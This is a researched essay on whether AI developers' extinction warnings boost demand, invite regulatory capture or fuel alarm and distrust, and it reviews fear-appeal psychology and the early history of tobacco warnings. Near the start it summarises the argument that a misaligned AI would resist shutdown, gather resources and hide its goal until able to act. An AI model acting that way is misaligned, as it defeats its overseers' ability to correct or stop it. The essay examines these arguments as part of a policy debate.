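# How public warnings about AI danger affect demand, trust and regulation

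## Why developers' warnings about their own AI are disputed

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train some of the most capable AI models, have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The companies still build and sell these models. Observers disagree about why the companies give these warnings and how the warnings affect sales, public trust and the laws governments pass.

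A danger warning is a public statement that AI could cause a catastrophe. It may come from a developer (a company that trains the most capable models), a developer's current or former staff, or outsiders. Many danger warnings concern existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The reasoning owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Richard Seymour rejects this reasoning but summarises it in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). According to his summary, a machine can gain abilities without gaining decent values, and training may leave it with a goal that nobody intended. Whatever the goal, the machine would then have a reason to resist shutdown, gather resources, and conceal the goal until it can act on it.

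It is odd for a company to warn the public about its own product. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares an Anthropic report about AI that improves itself beyond human control to an imaginary paper from Ford. The slick paper announces that Ford's F-150 pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. Industries under suspicion have usually played down their dangers. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the European group AlgorithmWatch, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that US cigarette executives met in December 1953 and agreed to call for more research. Even nuclear power companies, he adds, always minimised the risk of a catastrophe.

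### Who gives the warnings

People who warn about AI differ in what they stand to gain or lose by doing so. Executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, have a stake in the technology they warn about. Staff are in a different position, especially those who leave. Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to give up OpenAI equity worth millions of dollars in order to speak, and Jacob Coxon made headlines in September 2026 when he resigned from Anthropic with a warning. Outsiders such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, or Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, have no AI product to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares do have a book to sell, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but that is a smaller financial incentive than a trillion-dollar share offering.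 Some people also move between these groups, as Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, did when he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers.

Critics complain that audiences do not distinguish between these speakers. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, finds that journalists rarely ask where the claims come from because they assume that the people who make a technology must know best. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes the narrower complaint that the media too rarely distinguish between what colleagues believe, which an employee can testify to, and whether the human species will survive the decade.

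### Four claims about what the warnings do

The demand claim is that danger warnings make customers, investors or governments want AI more. Michael Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, makes this claim forcefully in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that developers' bets will pay off only if people use AI in every part of their thinking, at work and in private, and that people will do so only if they believe the technology is extraordinarily good. OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to make enormous share offerings, and investors at that price want the most powerful technology in history. Warning that AI could cause extinction makes it seem that powerful. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," Serazio writes. In his view, the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends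 them to be.

Serazio's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023 Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed, so the letter did not deter investors enough to matter. But this doesn't show that the letter attracted them, because the models also improved a great deal in those years and the companies advertised heavily in conventional ways. Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes that included empowerment and efficiency, so at least some of the advertising developers pay for is much more conventional than a warning of danger.

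Other versions of the demand claim identify particular channels. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) looks at system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. They resemble the side-effect notices in drug advertising, except that developers publish them voluntarily. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 told an alarming anecdote but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce it, and commentators then repeated the story. The article suggests that this is "perhaps" advertising no money could buy. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress potential investors. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, write that alarmist claims from Silicon Valley figures bring attention, political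 power and venture capital. They base this on earlier critical writing. Their own study coded 81 peer-reviewed papers for their definitions of AI, treatment of probability and assumptions about social conditions, so it did not test whether alarmist claims attract funding.

The capture claim is that danger warnings win developers the rules that suit them. It is named after regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists several ways this could happen. Executives and technologists could come to dominate the discussion of risk, telling regulators that the danger is terrifying and that "only we can help you". A company could call for regulation of some future superhuman system while its present products, which pose no risk of extinction, escape the rules. And an official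 worrying about extinction would have less time for copyright or surveillance. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, likewise told the BBC that the companies tell people to "look over here" and away from environmental damage and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Kayser-Bril supports the argument with a history. He says that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 dealt with documented problems and never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In 2023, while the EU's AI Act was being negotiated, executives called for a moratorium that none of them observed. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the language of the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules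 that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, by his account, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. This order of events is consistent with the capture claim, but also with ordinary lobbying or a fear of falling behind the United States, and Kayser-Bril offers no evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

The opposing "alarm" claim is that danger warnings frighten the public and raise support for restricting AI. Its holders include Yudkowsky and Soares, who hope it is true because they want the race to superintelligence stopped, and some people in the industry, who seem to fear it is true. A criminal complaint accuses a man of 20 of attacking Altman's house with a Molotov cocktail in April 2026, then driving to OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to kill everyone inside. Altman asked the public to lower the temperature of the debate, and Platformer's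 *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked him who had raised it. The same month, Fortune reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought AI companies needed to do "a much better job" of talking about AI.

Still, people also have reasons to be angry about AI that don't depend on believing it could cause extinction. A few days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data center, and left a note about data centers. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told Nautilus in 2024 that hatred of AI was growing in creative circles whose views had been fairly balanced about three years earlier, and blamed the industry's treatment of creators' rights.

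The final claim, about distrust, is that warnings of danger reduce their speakers' credibility or lose force with repetition. Newport argues that if developers believe their products may lead to widespread harm, the only moral course is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he argues, they are feeding the anxiety of millions for the benefit of a few shareholders. He calls the practice "doom trolling" and wants developers to behave like ordinary consumer companies, which explain what a product is good for and say they don't intend to end the world with it.

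The dilemma leaves out developers' own answer, that somebody will build the technology anyway and a careful builder is better than a careless one. Newport knows this answer but treats it as a pose. People who accept it can believe that a developer is both frightened and honest, while those who reject it take each new warning as further proof of hypocrisy. Surveys would be needed to find out how many people hold each view, and whether repeated warnings lose their effect. Serazio opens his article with a scene of panic over a rogue AI model, then reveals that it took place three and a half years earlier. Ball also finds it strange that old claims caused such a stir in September 2026. If repetition alone weakened warnings, that stir should have been smaller.

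The four claims can all be true. The same warning can lead an investor to buy shares and a voter to write to a senator, so the demand and alarm claims conflict only where they concern the same audience. The capture and alarm claims can both predict new laws, but they differ in whom those laws serve.

### Criti-hype

Much of the critics' case rests on the idea of "criti-hype," a term that Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021. Jacobin quotes its definition as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype." A critic accepts a seller's exaggerated claims about a product but calls it harmful instead of wonderful, which leaves readers more impressed by what the product can do.

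*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) shows how this might mislead lawmakers, using the example of emotion AI, software meant to detect people's feelings. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which assumes that the software works very well. Campaigners brought the discussion back to the harm the software was already doing. The paper borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for fears like that of mass manipulation, which are about problems it would be nice to have. It also concedes that criti-hype may be effective at stirring public opinion and perhaps governments, which nearly grants the alarm claim.

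Seymour applies the term "criti-hype" to the developers' own staff. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. Researchers describe regularities in its behaviour as "goals" because that helps them predict it, and then, he says, they slip into treating the goals as real causes that could produce further goals. But the comparison sits awkwardly with his argument, because a thermostat heats the room without having any inner life. What an AI system might do is likewise a question about its behaviour. Calling a warning criti-hype doesn't settle that question, since a warning depends on hype only if it exaggerates the system's power.

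Some critics of the industry have tired of seeing these warnings dismissed as marketing. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Glimmer list "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits that keep their own side from understanding what is going on.

### Whether the warners mean it

The idea that machines might replace humanity is much older than any company now selling AI. Samuel Butler raised it in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that improved itself could leave human intelligence far behind, and Yudkowsky's institute dates from 2000. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, gives a year-by-year account in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. When she went to stay with the people who worried about AI in 2009, there were about twenty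 of them in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In her first survey of AI experts, in 2016, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was already 5%.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who were early to worry about AI, answer the charge of fear-mongering in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they spoke to Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI, and told them the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also spoke to Amodei before he joined OpenAI, and advised him against his push to make AI systems ever larger. Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman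 machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity."

Altman and Musk gave the danger of AI as a reason for founding OpenAI. They meant it to be the responsible competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they thought it, too, was being reckless. This history refutes the notion that companies made up the danger to sell products. It also shows people responding to warnings about AI by building more of it, against the express advice of those who gave the warnings. However, Altman also said in 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies," and someone with that outlook might have founded an AI company even without the warnings.

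The founders' later statements are harder to interpret. When Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he discussed privacy, disinformation and economic effects but, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, not the threat to humanity's existence. By late 2023 he was saying that the world was heading for its best period ever. Amodei published a long and hopeful essay about AI in October 2024, when Anthropic was raising money. If talk of extinction reliably raised money, it would be odd to drop it at these times. The leaders of larger technology companies have mostly avoided such talk. Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. But the same facts also fit a cynical interpretation, in which Altman emphasized the danger while OpenAI needed idealistic recruits and support, then played it down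 when regulators began to listen. Under that interpretation, Zuckerberg and Bezos already had huge businesses and never needed to warn of extinction.

Sacrifices are better evidence of sincere concern than words. Kokotajlo put his equity at risk and Hinton gave up his job. Musk donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics first accused him of using the danger to increase sales, according to *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023). The survey concludes that the accusation "falls flat", but this is too quick, because Musk could have donated out of real concern and later used the same concern to increase sales. Sacrifices can also be ambiguous, because a developer that withholds a model as too dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, gives up some sales but gains a good deal of attention.

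Perhaps the most persuasive testimony that the warnings are sincere comes from opponents. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon, and the Anthropic colleague who backed him, believe everything they say. Marcus thinks the prediction of extinction by 2030 is absurd, but he values Coxon's account as evidence of what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think. On this evidence, much of the staff sincerely fears AI, as several founders did at the start. Outsiders cannot be sure whether any given statement by a chief executive today is sincere.

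### Why motive doesn't settle effect

Knowing whether a developer's warning was sincere would not show what effect it had. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument that whether talk of danger makes money for a company has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Sincere warnings can lead to more AI, as they did with OpenAI's founding. An executive could also exaggerate the danger to impress investors, and a voter who has never heard of the funding round could believe the warning and have a representative who backs a ban in response.

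The more careful critics accept this. Serazio says that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. *Views on AI aren't binary* argues that well-meaning academics and campaigners can serve corporate interests without intending to. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives met secretly to agree on a strategy, and thinks they more likely noticed that a story was working and kept telling it. A reader who replied to Grace's post said that the idea was obviously not invented as hype, but that he couldn't immediately rule out that companies now use it that way.

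Motive aside, though, the critics have shown little about the warnings' effects. They explain why a warning should increase sales or influence laws, then point to sales and laws. Showing that the warning caused either requires knowing what would have happened without it, which means asking the same questions about every case. One is who gave the warning, because an audience may discount an executive and believe a former employee. Another is what the speaker gave up by speaking, because a warning is harder to explain away if the speaker lost equity over it than if they only issued a press release.

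Whether people can act on a warning also matters. A smoker can quit, but a person who learns that a company across the ocean may end the world has no such obvious step to take. Vallor worries that the current story about AI weakens people's sense that they are free and responsible agents. Frightened people who feel helpless may well behave differently from those who have a remedy.

Evidence about a warning's effect also depends on what researchers measured after it and what they compared it with. A change in poll answers does not establish a change in purchases or laws. The record for AI covers only a few years, and many new products came out in most of those years that would have affected sales and opinion anyway. Public warnings about cigarettes, guns and medicines go back decades, so researchers have had time to measure what people did afterwards.

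## What research on fear appeals predicts

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing a threat. Psychologists have run experiments on them since the early 1950s, mostly with leaflets, films and lectures about subjects like smoking, HIV, tooth decay and dangerous driving. In a typical experiment, some participants see a frightening message while others see a milder one or none. The second group shows what people would have thought or done without the frightening message, a comparison that histories of AI investment and lawmaking lack.

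A complete fear appeal has two parts. One describes a danger as severe and likely, and the other recommends a response and explains why it works. According to *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), messages about environmental and technological risks often lack the second part. Many warnings about AI lack it too. The extinction statement of May 2023 called for the danger to be a global priority, but it named no law to support and recommended no action for readers.

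### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Researchers noticed early on that frightening messages sometimes fail. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three defensive reactions that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described in 1953: people stopped paying attention, grew aggressive towards the messenger, or avoided the message by forgetting it and playing down the threat. Howard Leventhal's parallel process model of 1970 separated two responses to a warning, dealing with the danger and dealing with one's own fear. Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, proposed in 1975 and later revised, identified four judgements that lead people to accept a warning: how severe the danger is, how likely it is to affect them, whether the remedy works, and whether they can carry it out.

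Leventhal couldn't explain what made a person take one path or the other, and Rogers explained why warnings succeed but said little about why they fail. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, combined their ideas to fill both gaps and called the result the extended parallel process model, or EPPM (Witte, 1992, *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*).

In the EPPM, a person who meets a warning first judges the threat, based on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the danger seems trivial or remote, they stop there and ignore the message. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 US health officials said that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people reacted, because they thought radon was not very serious and that their own homes had less of it than average.

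If the threat seems serious, the person becomes frightened and then judges efficacy, which also has two components. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. Someone who believes both will try to control the danger. For example, a person afraid of skin cancer who trusts sunscreen and can easily use it will put some on at the beach. Someone who thinks that nothing works, or that it is already too late, will try to control the fear instead. That person may deny the risk, avoid thinking about it, or decide that the message is manipulative. Either response is stronger when the perceived threat is greater.

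According to Witte, people reach a "critical point" when perceived threat begins to exceed perceived efficacy. Until then, a person with moderate confidence in a remedy will do more as the threat grows. Beyond that point, the danger seems insurmountable, so the person stops trying to address it and starts managing their fear instead. If Witte is right, making a warning more frightening can make it less effective, even when nothing else about it changes.

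The last of the three fear-control reactions is reactance. In his 1966 theory of reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel a threat to their freedom want to restore it, for instance by doing what a message forbids or by rejecting whoever sent it. Witte measures reactance by asking people whether a message tried to manipulate them. She also uses the word more broadly for lashing out at whoever seems to be producing the threat, and gives the example of angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor.

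### Scoring an audience

Witte turned this weighing of threat against efficacy into a diagnostic score, so that campaigners could test an audience before writing to it. People rate several statements about threat and several about efficacy, and the score is

score = perceived efficacy − perceived threat.

A positive score predicts danger control, and a negative score predicts fear control. In Witte's example, a person answers four questions about the threat of AIDS and four about condoms, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The threat answers add up to 22. If the efficacy answers add up to 7, the score is −15, and Witte expects denial or avoidance. If they add up to 23, the score is +1, and she expects the person to use condoms, even though the threat is the same.

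The same arithmetic can be used to compare two people. One is a smoker who sees a health warning that includes the number of a quitline, a telephone service that helps people stop smoking. The other reads that AI may cause human extinction. The numbers below are illustrative, not survey data.

| Two ratings for each, from 1 to 7 | Smoker with a quitline number | Reader of an AI extinction warning |
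|---|---|---|
| How likely the harm is | 5 + 4 | 4 + 4 |
| How severe it would be | 6 + 6 | 7 + 7 |
| **Perceived threat** | **21** | **22** |
| Whether the remedy works | 7 + 6 | 2 + 2 |
| Whether I can carry it out | 5 + 5 | 2 + 2 |
| **Perceived efficacy** | **23** | **8** |
| **Score** | **+2** | **−14** |

Both people feel about equally threatened. The smoker doubts quitting will be easy but knows it helps and knows whom to call. The other reader has no comparable step to take, so the model predicts that they will avoid the subject or reject the warning.

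The score skips the first stage of the model, so it can misclassify people who are not afraid. A sceptic might rate extinction from AI as maximally severe but give its likelihood the lowest possible rating. With the same low efficacy, this person would score −8 and seem to be controlling fear they do not feel. The opposite mistake occurs with radon. A homeowner who thinks little of the threat and finds the test easy would score well above zero but still not buy a test.

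In practice Witte standardises both sums before subtracting, so she measures each person against the group average. Standardised scores average zero in any group, so roughly half of almost any audience will score negative, however hopeful or desperate it is as a whole. In her two pilot studies of students who read messages about AIDS, 19 of 39 and 67 of 145 scored negative. The score can show who feels more helpless than others in the group, but not the point at which an entire public would give up.

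Witte acknowledges that the pilot results were also weak. Students with positive scores had better attitudes to condoms in both studies, but their intentions to use condoms and the behaviour they reported six weeks later did not differ significantly from those of other students. In the second study, they were slightly more likely than the others to call the message exaggerated or overblown, although the theory predicted the opposite.

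### What the pooled experiments found

Single experiments on fear appeals often have a few dozen participants and contradict one another, so researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses. These meta-analyses usually report effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

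In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen pooled results from more than a hundred articles to compare stronger fear appeals with weaker ones. An abridged French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), gives the correlations. Stronger appeals correlated with better attitudes (*r* = 0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15), which correspond to *d* values between about 0.2 and 0.3. Their correlation with defensive reactions was somewhat larger, at 0.20. Strong fear with a convincing remedy changed behaviour most, and strong fear with a weak remedy produced the most defensiveness.

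Threat and efficacy each made messages more persuasive, but the interaction between them was not significant. This did not fit the EPPM, which predicts that the effect of threat depends on the level of efficacy. Even with a weak remedy, a strong threat persuaded people more than a mild one did. Allen and Witte note that few studies were suitable for this analysis, and that an interaction is harder to detect than a simple effect.

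Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, blamed poor methods for the confusion and set much stricter rules. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently, in every combination, and measured behaviour instead of attitudes or intentions. Six studies qualified. In these, as the EPPM predicts, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). They concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only after pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

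*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It included any experiment that varied the amount of fear in a message, had a comparison group, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the more frightening message was closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for messages without one. Messages were also more effective when they recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), than when they recommended a lasting habit (0.21).

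Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average. They also tested whether fear appeals become less effective past a critical point, using the 21 samples that compared high with moderate fear. The difference was close to zero (−0.05), which is some evidence against a critical point, but the margin of error was wide enough that the extra fear could have modestly helped or hurt.

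Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, asked which kind of efficacy matters. They excluded studies that measured only attitudes and those that didn't describe the messages in enough detail to code what they said about the remedy. The 84 manuscripts they included contained 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, and the average effect was 0.31. This is hardly independent confirmation of the earlier 0.29, because they added only 15 comparisons to those they took from Tannenbaum and colleagues, and Dolores Albarracín worked on both projects.

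The new finding was that fear appeals were more effective when they told people that a remedy works (response efficacy), with an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they can manage the remedy (self-efficacy) made no detectable difference. Bigsby and Albarracín are cautious about the self-efficacy result because only one of their 84 manuscripts had varied self-efficacy on its own. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues that points the other way. There, interventions that raised people's sense of risk had an effect of 0.98 when they also raised both kinds of efficacy, and 0.38 when they raised only response efficacy. These interventions were not all fear appeals, and each group had only seven or eight studies.

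In a smaller analysis, Bigsby and Albarracín used only experiments that varied both fear and efficacy to estimate the effect of adding a remedy to a frightening message. The effect size was 0.79 across 19 comparisons. Peters and colleagues had found 0.71 for nearly the same question, so the two teams agree that frightened audiences respond strongly to a believable remedy.

There are many newer studies of fear appeals, but they show little about behaviour. A 2024 review of vaccination campaigns, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 or later. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that a frightening flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

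### Why researchers disagree about backfire

Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. In 2018 Gerjo Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues published an article whose title described confidence in fear appeals as a "false belief," and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published responses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, considers them ineffective.

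Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues define it as people moving away from the recommendation on average. Witte also counts denial, avoidance and resentment as failures, and these can increase even when the audience moves toward the recommendation on average. A warning that persuades sixty people and drives ten into denial will count as a success in a meta-analysis of attitudes.

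The teams also define low efficacy differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages with and without an efficacy statement. But Witte says that when a message offers no remedy, people rely on the beliefs they already have. Most smokers already know that quitting is good for them, so a frightening advertisement without advice does not leave them feeling helpless. To test the effect of helplessness, an experiment has to make people doubt the remedy. Researchers seldom do this, partly because it seems unethical to tell people that nothing will protect them.

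The few studies of messages that presented the remedy as ineffective or hard to carry out offer limited support for fears of a backfire. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which the message suggested that the remedy worked poorly, and the average effect was still positive, at 0.23. In ten where the message described the remedy as hard to carry out, the average effect was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Both groups of studies are small.

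Effects also vary widely around the average. *Appealing to Fear* includes a 2009 experiment by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella in which a strong threat had no effect on the intentions of 277 people who saw a message with low efficacy (−0.01), but a large effect on those of 278 who saw one with high efficacy (0.81). In another study, with only 22 people in each condition, the corresponding effects were −0.60 and 1.40. Fear appeals have also backfired in individual studies of vaccination. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to make them fear the diseases that vaccines prevent. The pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

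The evidence supports a weaker version of the EPPM. A fear appeal usually moves people a little in the intended direction, and moves them further if they believe in the remedy. Researchers have not shown that fear without a remedy generally makes behaviour worse. They know least about people who are frightened and convinced that nothing can be done, which is the condition most relevant to warnings about extinction.

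### From personal health to a collective danger

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health, and about half of their samples had participants aged 18 to 22. These people could reduce the danger by themselves, but nobody can do that with AI, because giving up chatbots does not make a person any safer from a catastrophe.

The remedies people propose for AI risk are laws, treaties and restraint by companies. Writing to a senator in support of these is easy, so self-efficacy for that step may be high. But the letter helps only if many other people write, the legislature acts, companies abroad don't carry on as before, and the new rules make AI safer. Doubt about any one of these is enough to make the letter seem pointless. If Bigsby and Albarracín are right that response efficacy matters most in a fear appeal, such doubt is a serious weakness in warnings about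 AI.

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "collective efficacy" for a group's shared belief that it can organise and carry out what its goal requires. Witte's questions about condoms do not measure this, and a version for AI would have to. Someone might feel powerless alone but think that a large movement could win, and that belief could be enough to make them join. An AI warning might therefore work better if it shows that other people are already acting than if it reassures readers that writing a letter is easy.

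Fear appeals about public problems have been less effective than fear appeals overall. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, the 11 comparisons on environmental and social topics had an average effect of 0.06 on intentions and behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found 0.24 for a similar category. The two figures come from different statistical methods, so the gap is only weak evidence that fear changes opinions about shared dangers more easily than it changes what people do, though that is plausible. Hardly any of the older experiments compared personal with shared threats. One that did, by F. A. Powell in 1965, tested threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation, and found effects of −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01 respectively. Each comparison involved fewer than thirty men, so the pattern may be due to chance.

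Climate change is a closer parallel, since it is also a global danger whose main remedies are political. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions in 63 countries. They collected data from July 2022 to July 2023, and *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* describes responses from 59,508 people. One intervention was a gloomy account of the consequences of climate change. Another had people write a letter to someone who would be alive in the future, and another aimed to make the problem feel closer to home. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task that paid for real trees.

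The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share information more than any other intervention, by about 12%. Writing the letter increased policy support the most, and making the problem feel closer increased belief the most, but each by less than 3%. None of the eleven interventions got people to work harder on planting trees, and several made them do less. The effects were largely limited to people who were not already sceptical about climate change.

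These climate findings suggest that an alarming message about AI could spread widely while changing political support only slightly and having no effect on action that takes effort. However, people have heard about climate change for decades, while many are hearing about extinction from AI for the first time, so their beliefs about AI may be easier to change. But they have fewer remedies in mind for AI than for climate change, where wind turbines and carbon taxes are familiar. Personal remedies are a poor substitute for political ones in any case. Another comparison of climate messages, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that giving people feedback on their own carbon footprints did not change their behavior.

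AI warnings also differ from most health warnings in who issues them. Most health warnings come from public health agencies, which don't sell the products they warn about, while some AI warnings come from the companies that develop AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected fear appeals from a corporation to persuade people less than those from a respected public institution or a friend, but too few studies described the source for them to test this. When a developer issues the warning, people who feel manipulated by it and people who are angry about the threat will blame the same company.

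The anger that a warning provokes may be politically useful. A smoker who resents the health department and keeps smoking gains nothing, but when the remedy is political, protest against the people producing a danger is one of the main ways to reduce it. Witte would classify angry protesters outside a nuclear plant as controlling their fear, but they may also get the plant closed. So a negative score on her scale does not show that a warning about AI has failed politically. The alarm claim, that danger warnings make the public want to restrict AI, could prove true through a reaction that the EPPM counts as defensive.

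Denial is just as hard to classify. Witte measures it by asking people whether a message was exaggerated, overblown or distorted. This is reasonable for warnings about AIDS, where the danger is beyond dispute. But Gary Marcus would presumably call a warning of extinction by 2030 all three, and his reasons have nothing to do with managing fear. Researchers who study AI warnings therefore cannot treat every dismissal as a defence against fear, and need to ask people why they disbelieve the message.

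Allen and Witte point out that participants in an experiment have to look at the message, while people at home can change the channel. Fear alone is also a poor predictor of what people will do next. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, who observed that you can't predict just from knowing people are afraid whether they will sell their shares, check the weather forecast or run.

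### Predictions for an AI warning

Suppose a developer or former employee warns that AI could kill everyone but doesn't say what people can do about it. The EPPM predicts that people who find this far-fetched will ignore it, as people ignored the warnings about radon. Those who find it plausible will be frightened without knowing what to do. Some will avoid the subject and carry on using AI at work, some will decide the warning is hype, and others will turn against the companies. Surveys should show more worry but little increase in organised action, apart from protest. If the critical point is real, repeating or intensifying the warning will make more people react in these ways. This would give the claimed distrust a cause other than boredom, but the 21 samples that compared high with moderate fear showed no decline in effectiveness at the higher level.

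A remedy should change this, but only if people believe in it. The frightened reader in the illustrative scores above began at −14. Giving that reader a senator's telephone number and a simple request might raise the two ratings for "whether I can carry it out" from a total of 4 to 13, but the score would still be −5. It would become positive only if the reader also had reason to think that the bill could pass and would work, which might raise the other two efficacy ratings from a total of 4 to 10 and bring the score to +1. People living near two French nuclear power stations showed a similar interest in remedies after the Chernobyl accident. In a poll that Witte reports, only 11% wanted information about the risk of accidents, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

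The EPPM also implies that a frightened public will support whichever remedy it finds credible. If the warning comes with a workable plan to halt the most dangerous research, fear should increase support for a halt (the alarm claim). If it comes with a licensing scheme that the largest developers helped write, the same fear could help them get that scheme (the capture claim). If the speaker says the best protection is for a careful company to build the technology first, frightened people may conclude that they should buy from that company or invest in it.

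## Cigarettes: pack warnings, company campaigns and regulation

Smokers can act on a warning by themselves, by quitting, so cigarettes are a favourable test of what a warning can do. Cigarettes were also the first US product required to carry a warning about a harm that isn't immediate, according to *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings* (Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2019). Earlier labelling laws covered products like sulfuric acid, which can injure people immediately. The cigarette label dates from 1966, so companies, courts and researchers have had sixty years to respond to it.

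### From denial to a mild label

In December 1953, after two studies linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of all but one of the major US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and founded a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they announced in full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the committee's job was to insist that nobody had proved smoking caused disease, while assuring smokers that the best scientists were investigating. In a memo that December, Hill & Knowlton complained that there was no way to "stop people from being interested in their health."

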